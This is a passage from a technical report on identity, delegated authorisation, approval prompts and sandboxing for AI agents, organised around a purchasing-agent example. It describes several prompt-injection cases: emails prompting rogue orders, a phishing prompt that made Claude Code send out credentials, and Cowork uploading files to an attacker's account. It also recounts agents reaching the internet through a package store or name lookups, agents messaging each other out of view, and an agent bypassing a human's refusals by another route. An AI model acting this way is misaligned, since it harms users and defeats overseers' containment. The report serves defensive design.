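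Xu and colleagues registered 100 identifiers, one after another, on an Ethereum test network. Each registration took about 15 seconds and would have cost about $0.88 at average prices for the year to November 2025. A complete check between two agents took about 13.5 seconds. Roughly half of that was the identity check, mostly spent waiting for the blockchain, and most of the rest was a small task, mostly spent waiting for the language model. The time hardly changed as the number of pairs rose from one to 50, so the system had not hit a bottleneck. But a test of 50 pairs on one virtual machine is weak evidence of how the system would perform with the "millions of AI agents" it is meant to serve.

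This expense and delay hardly matter for a purchasing agent that meets a new supplier once a week. But if it started 20 sub-agents every morning and registered each one, it would spend nearly $18 a day, and each sub-agent would wait 15 seconds before starting.

The design removes the central provider of identifiers, but it still needs trusted issuers. The security proof assumes that issuers and controllers do their work correctly, and somebody has to decide which issuers belong on the list. A firm that uses the design gets an identifier that no single company can withdraw, but it must guard the administrative key itself and has no provider to turn to if the key is lost. Inside one organisation, workload identity is quicker and does not need a blockchain. DIDs make more sense between organisations with no common authority, provided they can agree on issuers.

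### NIST's consultation

NIST has started with agents inside organisations. The concept paper by Booth and colleagues, open for comment from 5 February to 2 April 2026, initially excludes external agents from untrusted sources, so it would cover the purchasing agent but not the suppliers' agents. Besides the question about fixed or temporary identities, Booth and colleagues ask what counts as strong authentication for an agent, and how to issue, update and revoke its keys. They also ask whether to tie identities to particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries, and how to link an agent's actions to a human's approval so that nobody can later deny them.

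The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the programme entry for a conference talk on 10 November. A group at the OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains a widely used login standard, told NIST that the identity systems agents rely on are still maturing and cannot yet give results as detailed as users and agents expect.

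NIST's August post, which drew on these comments, recommends that each agent have its own identifier and credentials, bound to the identity of the user or system that operates it, instead of using a person's login. In September, NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), a second post in the series, followed on 27 October. The project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, links to a summary of the comments and invites further feedback with no closing date. NIST intends to finish with a practice guide based on example systems it builds from commercial products. For now, firms have a list of suitable standards and some advice on what to avoid, but no tested NIST design to copy.

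### A genuine agent with an intruder's instructions

The concept paper also asks how to prevent prompt injection, but proof of identity does very little to prevent it. Suppose a supplier's email contains hidden text that causes the purchasing agent to order 10,000 brackets. The harness has a valid certificate and signs the order with the correct key. The order system checks the certificate and signature, and both are valid because the order did come from the purchasing agent.

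Workload identity cannot detect the change, because the email alters neither the container image nor the account. If the firm also checked a hash of the agent's stored notes, it could detect that they had changed, but they change in every session, and the hash would not show whether a new sentence in them is true.

Xu and colleagues accept that authentication alone is insufficient, so AgentDID also tests an agent's current state. The tests would still miss the bracket order, because an agent deceived by an email can summarise a passage and fetch the date as well as before. If the injected text arrived in the shared conversation, both agents have it and their hashes match. If it arrived by another route, a compromised agent can return the hash of the shared conversation and leave out everything else it has read. The paper's proof treats a false hash as a forged signature, but a compromised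 agent has the real key and can sign a false hash without forging anything.

SpruceID, a digital identity company that responded to NIST, compares prompt injection to a presentation attack on a biometric system, such as holding a photograph up to a face scanner. The comparison is useful because the scanner's matching software may work perfectly and still accept the photograph. However, a scanner can check for depth or movement that a photograph lacks, while an injected email may be a genuine email from a supplier, with no equivalent sign that something is wrong.

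Strong identity could make a successful injection more harmful, because the recipient has more reason to trust a signed order and less reason to telephone the firm. But it keeps out impostors who have no access to the agent. It also makes a successful injection easier to deal with afterwards, because if the firm can trace the order to one agent, it can withdraw that agent's certificate and leave the others running.

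### Privacy

A supplier that can trace an order to the firm can also learn about the firm's other dealings. If the purchasing agent uses one identifier everywhere, two suppliers that compare records will see that it is asking both for quotes. A personal agent's single identifier could connect its user's visits to a pharmacy, a job site and a political group, even if none of them knew the user's name. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that repeated checks can reveal sensitive patterns in an agent's behaviour, but leave the problem to future work. Their design also puts the record of an agent's keys on a public blockchain, where it is practically impossible to erase.

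The main argument for traceability is that somebody has to answer for the damage an agent does. In *Our comments to NIST*, Wilkinson (2026) argues that agent security starts with verifying the identity of the human behind the agent. Wilkinson writes for Persona, which sells identity verification, but the argument has some support from Moltbook, where one person could register any number of agents. Moltbook also shows the danger of storing owners' identities. Its database linked agents to the email addresses of more than 17,000 owners, and anyone could read those addresses. The leak would have been far worse if the site had collected passport scans.

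Giving an agent a different identifier for each supplier it deals with would make it harder for suppliers to match their records. The agent's operator would keep the link to the owner and disclose it only after fraud or on a court's order. Under AgentDID, the agent would need a separate registration for each supplier, which would cost about $26 for 30 suppliers. It would also need a separate set of credentials for each one, because a credential is valid for only one identifier. Using several identifiers would also make it easier for a banned agent to return under a new name. Anonymous credentials, a cryptographic technique, can reduce that problem by letting a person prove that they belong to a verified group without revealing which member they are, although the verifier still has to trust whoever admitted the members.

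The objection is weaker in trade between firms, because a purchase order already names the buyer, than it is for an agent that reads public web pages for a private person. Most site operators have never needed to know which individual is reading their pages, and a signature from the company that runs the agent would give them someone to complain to or block.

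## How authority is passed to an agent and taken back

An injected order for 10,000 brackets passes authentication because it comes from the purchasing agent. It should fail authorisation, the decision on whether the agent may take this action for this principal at this moment. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that an agent may hold a valid token and still lack the authority for a specific request.

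The purchasing agent can spend the firm's money only because a person has given the agent some of their own authority to do so. The agent may pass part of that authority to a sub-agent. The delegation chain is the sequence of principals and agents through which authority for an action has passed.

### One purchase, four tokens

An access token is a signed statement, valid for a limited time, that a service accepts as evidence of permission. In OAuth, the standard behind most screens that ask whether an app may use your account, an authorisation server issues these tokens. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) defines how a program can trade one token for another to act for someone at another service. The program sends the server a subject token, which identifies the person it is acting for, and an actor token, which identifies the program. The server issues a new token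 identifying both the person and the program if its policy allows the exchange.

Suppose the purchasing manager wants £3,800 worth of brackets, and the purchasing agent delegates payment to a sub-agent. The example below uses fields from the standard with invented values.

| Who holds the token | Acting for | Current actor | Accepted by | Scope | Valid for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing manager | Manager | None, but the purchasing agent may become one | Authorisation server | All purchasing work | 1 hour |
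| Purchasing agent | Manager | Purchasing agent | Order system, payment sub-agent | Order brackets and pay for them, up to £3,800 | 1 hour |
| Payment sub-agent | Manager | Sub-agent | Payment service | Pay one invoice | 5 minutes |
| Payment service | Manager | Payment service | Banking gateway | Send that one payment | 1 minute |

The manager logs in and receives the first token, which includes a field naming the purchasing agent as a permitted actor. The agent sends this token and its own token to the authorisation server and receives the second. It passes the second token to the sub-agent with the invoice, and the sub-agent exchanges it for the third. The payment service makes the last exchange. At each exchange, the manager remains the subject, the newest program becomes the current actor, and the earlier actors move into a nested list.

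An investigator can read the whole chain from that list. But under the standard, services are supposed to base their decisions only on the subject and the current actor, and to treat earlier actors as there for information only. If the firm stops trusting the purchasing agent, the payment service has no basis in the standard for refusing the sub-agent's token, so the authorisation server has to refuse the exchange.

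An ordinary OAuth scope is a short string, such as "payments", whose meaning each service defines. Limiting a payment to £3,800 and one supplier requires an extension such as Rich Authorization Requests, which can describe a single transaction in detail. Without one, the payment service may correctly validate a token that permits far more than the manager agreed to. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes the same problem when permission to send one summary to one person becomes a general permission to send mail.

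### Why the agent should not use the manager's login

If the agent presents only the manager's token in the exchange, the new token names only the manager. Jones and colleagues call this impersonation, because the receiving service cannot tell the agent from the manager. The payment log then shows that the manager paid the invoice. The firm also cannot withdraw the agent's access without locking the manager out. The agent may also be able to do everything else the manager can, such as approve expenses.

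According to *AI Identity* (2026), developers who apply OAuth to agents without modifying it either replay the user's token or issue broad keys that never change. Both practices make it hard to establish who did what. Some firms record the agent separately, but they do so in different ways. McGuinness's draft, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, would standardise three fields: one for the registered software, one for the person who authorised the work and one for the agent doing it.

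### Narrowing the scope at each step

The payment sub-agent reads invoices from outsiders. If an invoice contains a successful injection, the attacker can do whatever the sub-agent's token permits, so the token should permit as little as possible. This is usually called scope attenuation, which means that each delegation may reduce the set of permitted actions but never enlarge it.

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, simulated 2,000 delegations in an environment with 8,100 possible actions. When the main agent passed its own broad token to a sub-agent, an attacker who controlled the sub-agent could reach all 8,100 actions. When a broker issued a narrower token at each step, the attacker could reach 1.5 on average. This difference follows almost directly from how the simulation defines the tokens, and both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells access control for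 agents. Their review of existing software is more informative. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, three common frameworks for building agents, had no built-in limits on delegated authority by default. MCP ties a token to one server but does not narrow it between agents.

Token exchange allows a new token to have a narrower scope but does not require it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* warns that a program can request and receive a wider scope than an earlier agent in the chain held. To prevent this, a server must compare the two scopes, but *AI Identity* notes that services have no shared vocabulary for doing so. For example, it may be unclear whether "orders.write" in one system permits more than "purchasing" in another.

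Macaroons and Biscuits are token formats that let any holder add a restriction, such as "only this invoice", but let nobody remove one. The purchasing agent could therefore narrow a token without contacting a server. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) explains that narrowing tokens offline avoids the delay of using a central server but makes them harder to revoke.

Narrow tokens can also permit more than the issuer intended. *Bounded Agents* (2026) observes that a token for reading documents and sending email does not prevent an agent from emailing those documents to a stranger. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, an agent with permission to buy one item delegates to two purchasing agents, each allowed to buy one, and the firm gets two items even though both agents stay within their limits. Preventing this requires a shared record in which an agent reserves the item before buying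 it, and checking the record and making the reservation must happen in a single step.

### The confused deputy

A "confused deputy" is a privileged program that someone with fewer rights tricks into acting for them. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true story" about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. The compiler had permission to write in its home directory, where it stored usage statistics, and it let users name a file for debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which the user had no permission to write to, and the compiler overwrote it because the file was in that same directory. Hardy traces the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, its own permission and the user's, and no way to specify which one to apply.

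The purchasing agent can have the manager's authority, the firm's credentials and a supplier's email in the same text. Surapani and colleagues describe a failure that starts when a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in a mailbox, which requires only reading. One message asks for a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that the task was read-only, and the sub-agent pays. The payment service receives a valid credential and has no way to detect that the request came from an email.

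Token exchange that properly narrows permissions would stop that payment, because a token for reading mail could not be exchanged for one that allows payments. It would also stop the warehouse worker from using the purchasing agent to order a drill. The agent in that case should act with the user's permissions instead of its own, according to *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026).

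Hardy's remedy was a capability, a reference that both identifies a thing and grants access to it. Instead of a general right to pay and an invoice number, the sub-agent would receive a token that works for only one invoice. This helps considerably, but the agent still has to choose the invoice. If its job is to pay suppliers and an email misleads it into accepting a false invoice, the token won't prevent the payment, because the manager, the agent and the token all have the necessary rights. Zhou and Zhang suggest deciding in advance what each source of information may influence. A supplier's email could then supply a price, but a change of bank account would have to come from another source.

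### When the task outlasts the token

An hour is a sensible lifetime for an access token, but a purchasing agent's task can last much longer. If the manager tells the agent to keep brackets in stock until spring, the first token will expire before most suppliers have replied. The agent can continue with a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that it trades for new access tokens without the manager being there. Jones and colleagues say that servers will not normally issue a refresh token in an exchange but may do so when the user is absent, which is the case for most of the time that a long-running agent operates.

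The one-hour limit then mainly restricts how long a thief can use a stolen access token. The agent keeps its access for as long as the refresh token lasts, and so does anyone who steals that token. Theft is a practical risk, as TechTarget's *How to fix cybersecurity's agentic AI identity crisis* reports that researchers scanning OpenClaw installations on the internet found OAuth tokens stored in plain text.

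Renewing a token also does not check whether its purpose still holds. If the firm's engineers drop the product that needed the brackets in the third week, the token, its scope and the agent are unchanged, but the next order wastes money. Surapani and colleagues call this authorisation decay. A call that was valid as the first step of a task may be invalid by the fiftieth because the task is finished, the user has changed the instructions or the data involved has become more sensitive. A token can also expire while the task is still under way. The agent then has to ask for a new one, and its only record of what the first was for may be an unreliable compressed summary in its notes.

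The defences they list include a maximum number of uses, an expiry date for the task as well as the token, and checkpoints at which someone reauthorises the work. Each checkpoint takes some of a person's attention, and if there are too many, people start granting broad permissions to avoid being asked again.

### Revocation down the chain

If the manager leaves the firm at ten past nine, an administrator can revoke the manager's token, but tokens issued in exchange for it may keep working. Jones and colleagues state that an exchange does not tightly link the old token to the new one. Extending a revocation to the new token may be desirable, but whether this happens depends on the implementation. A service that checks only the signature and expiry time will accept the agent's token until it expires at ten o'clock.

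*xChk* (2026) describes a system that records each agent's parent. When an administrator deletes an agent, the system finds all its descendants and revokes them and their keys. This is simple as long as each agent has one parent. If two managers share a price-comparison agent, removing one manager should not stop the other from using it. Zhou and Zhang cite a design called VERA that keeps a shared agent's access while at least one independent line of authority to it remains valid.

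The effect of revocation depends on how far the work has got. Revocation can stop the agent from reading a supplier's price list again, but prices already in the agent's notes need separate controls. It does not cancel an order that the supplier's system has received or recall a sent email. If a payment request has timed out, revocation stops the agent from trying again but does not establish whether the first attempt went through, so Zhou and Zhang recommend treating the money as possibly spent until the payment service confirms the outcome. Conventional systems avoid double payments by giving each retry the same identifier, but an agent may respond to a timeout by splitting the order or switching to another tool, and then the identifiers no longer match.

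### Approval by a person

Many designs require a person to approve irreversible actions in advance. Surapani and colleagues propose letting an agent perform low-risk reads with a narrowly scoped token and a log, having the service check medium-risk operations, and asking the owner again before payments, deletions, permission changes and messages to outsiders. However, people who answer many requests stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue.

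The largest experiment on how people respond to permission prompts is in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these figures to support making the classifier the default, and the testers had little to lose in a test environment. In real use, though, its customers approve 97% of permission prompts. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so people seem to look harder at larger, less frequent decisions.

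In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people over months as they reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public projects. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and comments per review fell by 22%. The agents' code may have improved in that time, which would make some of the extra approvals reasonable.

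Approval prompts that give more information help people reject unsafe requests. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny requests in email, document and procurement tasks. The volunteers approved 55% of the unsafe requests when they saw a short description of the next action, but 24% when they saw the original instructions, the full history and a statement of the combined consequence. With the fuller prompt, they also took about 33 seconds instead of 16 and approved slightly fewer of the legitimate requests. Most of the gain came from the added information. The benefit of stating the consequence, compared with a plain log of the same facts, was too uncertain to rely on.

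Permission rules that users wrote in advance blocked 20 percentage points less overreach (actions beyond what the user had requested) than asking about every action did, in a study of 113 people without software backgrounds by Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* Participants who wrote their own rules chose "ask me" for 114 of 140, which sent most decisions back to them. They then approved most of the actions that went beyond their requests.

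So adding more approvals may make an operator less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited and says each question uses some of it up. This is a reason for the purchasing agent to ask about a new supplier's bank details but not about each stock query. The approval prompt should also say whether the action can be undone, as *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends. One practitioner in the study had refused several requests, but the agent carried on by another route. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests testing whether approval works by planting faulty proposals, which are blocked before they take effect, and counting how many the reviewers catch.

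### The "Controlled Autonomy" study

*Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (Ali, Mavroeidis and colleagues, November 2026) measured how much each kind of automatic check adds. It tested a prototype in which the agent only proposes actions and a separate program decides whether to run them. Of the 2,000 artificial requests given to the prototype, 1,093 were attacks of eight kinds, 555 were requests it should permit, and the rest were harmless in intent but broke a rule.

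The first checks were rules about which role may use which tool and data. Next came tenant binding, which restricts each customer organisation of a shared service to its own data. The policy layer then added a minimum level of trust for delegated requests and a risk score. The last two checks were a signed credential for the request and attestation, which is evidence that the program about to carry out the action is running the expected code.

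| Checks in place | Attacks that got through, of 1,093 | Proper requests refused, of 555 | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role rules | 356 (32.6%) | 0 | Under 0.001 ms |
| Role rules and tenant binding | 303 (27.7%) | 0 | Under 0.001 ms |
| Full policy | 278 (25.4%) | 26 (4.7%) | Under 0.001 ms |
| Policy and signed credentials | 270 (24.7%) | 26 (4.7%) | Under 0.001 ms |
| Policy and attestation | 270 (24.7%) | 26 (4.7%) | Under 0.001 ms |
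| All checks, with a signed record of each decision | 270 (24.7%) | 26 (4.7%) | About 0.1 ms |

Tenant binding, an ordinary access rule, brought the largest improvement and refused no legitimate requests. The pattern held across ten sets of requests. Credential checks and attestation appear to add the same small improvement because every forged credential in the main test came with altered code. When Ali and colleagues tested the two faults separately, each check caught cases that the other missed. The reported delays exclude network and model time, so a real system would be slower.

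About 58% of the memory-poisoning attacks and 47% of the prompt injections got through with every check in place. These requests were for a permitted tool and permitted data, so only the risk score could flag them. A stricter risk threshold cut the share of attacks that got past the policy from 25.4% to 17.0%, but raised wrongful refusals from 4.7% to 18.6%.

The percentages are weak evidence of real attack rates, because the same team designed the attacks and the rules, and the tests used no live model. The isolation layer was a stand-in that created no barrier between programs, so the study did not measure isolation. Its tokens never expired, and an exact copy of an earlier valid request would have been accepted, so the study did not test the problems of long tasks either.

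Ali and colleagues also tried two simple rules on AgentDojo, a public benchmark of injection attacks on agents. A recipient had to appear in the user's request or the organisation's directory, and high-risk actions such as deletion needed a matching word in the request. When they replayed the benchmark's recorded actions, the rules blocked 523 of 588 attacks that would have had an outside effect and left 91 of 97 legitimate tasks untouched. The missed attacks included a phishing link sent to a real colleague. Similarly, the rules would stop a payment to an unknown account but allow an order for 10,000 brackets from a supplier the firm already uses.

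## Isolating an agent's code, files and network access

Authorisation checks happen when the purchasing agent asks another service to do something, but not when a program the agent wrote opens a file on the agent's machine. Suppose the agent writes a short program to compare delivery costs, and an email containing injected instructions leads it to add a few lines that collect saved passwords and send them to a stranger. The order system and the payment service never receive a request they could refuse, so the sandbox has to stop the theft, either by keeping the passwords out of the program's reach or by limiting its outbound access (the network destinations it can reach).

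Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a test of a similar theft. An Anthropic researcher sent an employee a phishing email containing a ready-made prompt for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Most of the prompt looked like routine set-up, but one step had the agent send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instructions came from the agent's own user, a classifier that detects departures from the user's wishes had nothing to flag. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and outbound traffic would have prevented the theft.

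### Four levels of isolation

Programs access files, memory and devices through the kernel, the core of the operating system. The levels of isolation differ mainly in how much of the host machine's kernel the agent's code can reach.

Without isolation, an agent runs as an ordinary program under someone's account and can read whatever that person can. This setup is common. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) reports a survey of 68 people who use coding agents, of whom 26 ran them in a sandbox and 35 had never used one. The respondents came from Prasakis's professional network, a start-up community and a university, and many worked in security, so sandbox use may be lower among agent users in general.

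A container gives code its own view of files, running programs and the network, but the code still uses the host's kernel. An operator can weaken this isolation by giving the container special privileges or access to sensitive folders. A lighter option uses rules built into the operating system to confine a program without packaging it separately. After Anthropic added such a sandbox to Claude Code, the agent asked for permission 84% less often because it no longer needed approval for each action inside the sandbox.

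The software gVisor puts a substitute kernel between a container and the host's kernel. The substitute handles most of the container's requests itself, so malicious code has to break the substitute first, and even then it gets only limited access to the host's kernel.

A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel, so a flaw in that kernel does not directly expose the host. To escape, code has to exploit a flaw in the hypervisor, the program that runs the virtual machine, or in one of the simulated devices, such as the display. Small virtual machines called microVMs leave out most of those devices. The speed figures below come from Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents*.

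| Level | Shared with the host | What a flaw exposes | Cost in speed | Cost in convenience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No boundary | Files, accounts, network and kernel | Everything the user can reach, without any flaw | None | None |
| Container | The kernel and any connected folders | The host and its other containers, through a kernel flaw | Low | Someone must prepare the software and choose safe settings |
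| Container with gVisor | Limited use of the kernel, and any connected folders | Part of the host's kernel, which may need a second flaw to exploit | Almost none for calculation, but up to 200 times slower for some heavy file work | Some build tools have compatibility problems |
| Virtual machine | The hardware, the hypervisor and any connected folders | The host, through a hypervisor or device flaw | High in general, though a microVM can start in under 125 milliseconds | Files and network need separate connections, and the host's security software cannot see inside |

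Start-up time matters most for very short jobs. *Sandlock* (2026) argues that containers and microVMs are too heavy for a Python program that runs for 50 milliseconds. It is designed to start in under 10 milliseconds by using restrictions built into the Linux kernel, so the code still shares the host's kernel. The purchasing agent could avoid repeated start-ups by keeping one virtual machine running all day, but anything harmful that one program left behind would still be there for the next.

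Opinions differ on how far to rely on a virtual machine. Anthropic found standard hypervisors and gVisor dependable in its products, and the failures were in parts it had built around them. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes a tester of the model GPT 5.6-Cyber who concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine cannot contain an agent skilled in hacking, because it has too many features to exploit. Anthropic was describing everyday products, whereas the tester had told a hacking model to escape. A virtual machine is probably a strong defence against instructions injected into a supplier's email, but it is weaker against a model with advanced hacking skills, so an operator running such a model needs other barriers as well.

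The strength of the boundary also matters less if parts of the agent run outside it. Claude Code's sandbox for shell commands does not cover the agent's built-in tools or its MCP servers, which are programs that give it more tools. Anthropic also offers a way to enclose the whole process. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) warns that one unsandboxed helper can undo the protection, because a sandbox works only if every relevant effect passes through it.

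Isolating every part of an agent has its own problems. Anthropic first ran all of Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, in a virtual machine, and any failure at start-up made the product unusable. It then moved the agent's loop out of the virtual machine but kept the generated code inside. It also moved the local MCP servers out, partly because some needed a database on the user's computer. Administrators now have to decide which of those servers to trust, as they would with any other installed software.

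### What 70 projects use

*Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (Hu, April 2026) examines how builders of agent software handle isolation. It covers 70 publicly available projects, 67 of them open source, from a list that Hu froze on 23 March. AI agents helped find and read the relevant code under a fixed procedure, and human researchers checked the evidence and made the final classifications. An audit of 15 projects found 94% initial agreement.

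| Isolation | Share of projects | Security log | Share of projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | None | 40% |
| Separate process | 45% | Basic text log | 35% |
| Container | 31% | Structured records of actions and actors | 20% |
| WebAssembly, a restricted environment for running code | 7% | Tamper-evident log | 5% |

A separate process helps contain crashes and can limit memory use, but on its own it may leave the user's files readable. In total, 62% of the projects use either a separate process or no isolation, both of which are weaker than a container. Tamper-evident logs, which reveal later changes, are even rarer than containers, with only three or four projects using them.

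These percentages are shares of projects, not of agents in use, so a harness used by a million people counts the same as a small one. An operator can also run a harness that has no sandbox of its own inside a virtual machine. Some of Hu's other figures are inconsistent. Hu reports that 89% of projects combine containers with structured security policies, which is impossible if only 31% use containers. The broad pattern, with moderate isolation common and strong logging rare, is more reliable than the exact percentages.

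### Limiting outbound access

Isolating files does not stop a program from sending out the files it is supposed to read. The purchasing agent's code has to read supplier quotes to compare them, and a rival would pay for those quotes.

The safest starting point is to refuse all outbound traffic and then open only the connections a task needs. OpenAI's coding agent Codex starts with network access off, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a stricter design in which each job runs in a microVM that has no network card and can communicate only with programs on its host. This also prevents an agent from communicating through website name lookups, which send messages to an outside server. Ghosh cites a report from OpenAI that one of its research agents reached an outside chatbot through such lookups, which the network filter did not cover.

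Most agents need some network connections, so operators keep a list of allowed destinations and enforce it with a proxy, a program that makes connections for other programs. In Ghosh's design, when the purchasing agent's code requests a supplier's catalogue, the request goes to a proxy on the host. The proxy compares the site's name with the list and looks up its numerical address. It refuses addresses inside the firm's private network and the special addresses from which programs on rented servers can obtain cloud credentials. It then connects to the exact address it checked, so redirecting the name after the check has no effect on the connection. If the site is not on the list, the request waits up to two minutes for a person to approve it.

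When traffic is encrypted, many proxies can read only the site name that the program supplies, and a program can sometimes name an allowed site while sending its traffic to another. Ghosh's proxy compares the requested name with the name given at the start of the encrypted connection. A proxy can also decrypt the traffic, inspect it and encrypt it again, but the operator must then install a special certificate in the sandbox.

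Checking destinations does not stop an agent from telling an approved party too much, a problem Tran and colleagues raised. Anthropic learned from an outside report that Cowork had this weakness. Hidden instructions in a file led Claude to upload the user's documents to Anthropic's own service under an attacker's account. The proxy allowed the upload because Cowork needs that service to function, so it was on the list of approved destinations. Anthropic now describes an allowed domain as a "capability grant" because it gives the agent every function available there. It added a proxy that accepts only requests carrying the sandbox's own session token. If the purchasing firm allows a file-sharing site because one supplier uses it, a thief with an account on that site can also receive the firm's files.

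A second firewall limits the damage if the first fails. Code that takes over the machine enforcing its network rules can rewrite those rules, so the second firewall must run somewhere the code cannot change. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* sets out two layers for high-risk research, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding computer cluster. Further controls are meant to keep any workload or compromised service from altering its own boundary or opening a new route. The layers are only partly independent if one administrator copies the same faulty list into both.

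GitHub uses a separate, privileged container as the firewall for its Agentic Workflows. That container sets the network rules and then starts the agent's container. This prevents the agent from changing the rules, but GitHub acknowledges that the protection depends on the kernel of the virtual machine where both containers run.

### When "no internet" is not true

An agent in a sandbox with no direct internet connection can sometimes still reach the internet through a server it is allowed to contact. Suppose the firm blocks everything except an internal package store, a server that supplies software libraries. When the agent requests a library that the store doesn't have, the store downloads it from the internet. If the agent can choose what address the store fetches, or put data into the request, it can reach the internet through the store even though the firewall is correctly allowing only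 the intended connections.

OpenAI calls this indirect route "transitive" internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, its agents exploited flaws in a permitted package store to get online, and how agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged messages there. Such a route can exist without a flaw. Ghosh acknowledges that even an approved service for the Go programming language can pass workspace data onward, because it fetches things for its callers.

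Before claiming that a sandbox has no internet access, an operator has to check what each permitted service can reach, both directly and through other services. A search tool, a mail server or a sub-agent with wider permissions could provide a route to the internet. The operator also has to check where agents can write, because a store that lets them upload files can carry messages between them even if it has no connection to the outside world.

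One remedy is a store of saved copies that fetches nothing new at the agent's request. OpenAI's plan bars high-risk workloads from internet access, whether direct or through other systems. They can use only a cached service, for specific needs. The plan allows live fetching for other research case by case. Keirstead, a security expert who spoke to The Stack, suggested that agents should request packages from people or other agents, who would place them in a read-only location. This removes the automatic connection but adds a delay. If another agent does the fetching, that agent has internet access while reading requests from an agent that may be compromised.

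### Keeping credentials outside

Limiting an agent to approved network destinations does not protect a key that the agent can read, because the agent may be able to send the key to one of those destinations. Anthropic's hosted agents avoid this problem by keeping credentials in a vault, and several other systems use the same principle.

Ghosh's version puts a placeholder in the sandbox instead of the real key. The agent's code includes the placeholder in its request to a supplier's portal. The proxy checks that the operator has linked the key to that exact site, then replaces the placeholder with the key in one specified field. On traffic it can read, the proxy blocks the placeholder anywhere else and removes the key from the site's replies. An attacker who steals the placeholder cannot use it on another machine.

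GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes keeping the authentication tokens for its language models in a separate proxy, and Docker likewise adds credentials for AI services outside its sandboxes. In some designs, the agent's execution environment has to contain a key. OpenAI gives this environment a key that can connect it to OpenAI's service but cannot authorise any other action there.

The proxy can enforce approval only if the agent has no other way to use the account. Ali and colleagues assume in their design that the agent holds no credentials for its tools, that the gateway attaches them only after approving an action, and that every outbound connection goes through the gateway. If the purchasing agent also had the portal password in its notes, it could log in without the gateway supplying it.

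This arrangement prevents theft of the key but not misuse of the account, because the proxy also adds the correct key to an injected order. The proxy is also a valuable target, since it may hold the keys for many agents.

### Separating agents from one another

If a firm's purchasing and payroll agents share a folder, a prompt injection in a supplier's catalogue may reach salary records. Separate sandboxes prevent this only if the agents also have separate storage and accounts. *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)* (Perot and Chen, 2026) describes an example in which three agents each run in their own gVisor sandbox with their own set of capabilities. The agents exchange messages in one visible place, a chat server.

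A container can lose its isolation from the host through the software that manages it. An agent that builds programs may need to start its own containers, and an easy way to allow this is to connect it to the host's Docker Engine. That would give the agent full access to the user's environment, so Docker runs a separate engine for each sandbox.

Isolation can also weaken over time. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) recommends a new sandbox for each session, because a sandbox that persists across users can carry contamination from one user to the next. But a long-running agent has to keep some information between sessions. The purchasing firm could delete the sandbox every evening and keep the agent's notes in separate storage that no other agent can open. Deleting the sandbox would remove a malicious program left on its disk, but any false statement in the notes would remain.

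The agent needs some files inside the sandbox, and stronger isolation does not protect those files from it. Prasakis's sandbox for Macs automatically connects the user's current folder, and Prasakis accepts that the agent can edit or destroy anything in it. Cowork lets users make a folder read-only, or writable without permission to delete. The agent can still read a password in a configuration file if the folder is read-only. Ghosh's system gives the agent a copy of the folder without its known credential files, and the host checks each changed file before applying the agent's changes to the original.

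### What isolation costs in usefulness

The purchasing agent cannot do much without software packages, web search and accounts at other companies. Each substitute for open network access leaves out something the agent may need. A prepared image can include the usual packages but not one the agent needs for the first time. Saved search results may lack the current price of steel. A proxy can log in to known portals, but the agent can't use a new supplier's portal until someone sets up an account.

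GitHub describes a trade-off between keeping secrets from coding agents and giving them the broad access to compilers, scripts and repositories that their work requires. Among the 33 current and former sandbox users in Prasakis's survey, eight had trouble with networking, eight disliked having to set everything up again, and seven found file sharing difficult or slow. But 60% of the people who had never used a sandbox had not considered using one, and only about a quarter thought it wasn't worth the effort. The sample is small, but the results suggest that turning isolation on by default could matter more than making it easier to use.

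Published practices strike this balance differently because they cover different work.

| Practice | Intended for | Network access | How the agent gets what it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's practices for outside testers | Hacking tests of models with reduced safeguards | By default, only the model's own interface | Exceptions after a review of whether monitors can stop out-of-scope runs |
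| OpenAI's plan for research | High-risk workloads | No direct or transitive internet access | A cached service for specific needs |
| OpenAI's own use of Codex | Employees' coding work | Expected destinations | Approval for unfamiliar sites, and web search from a cache |
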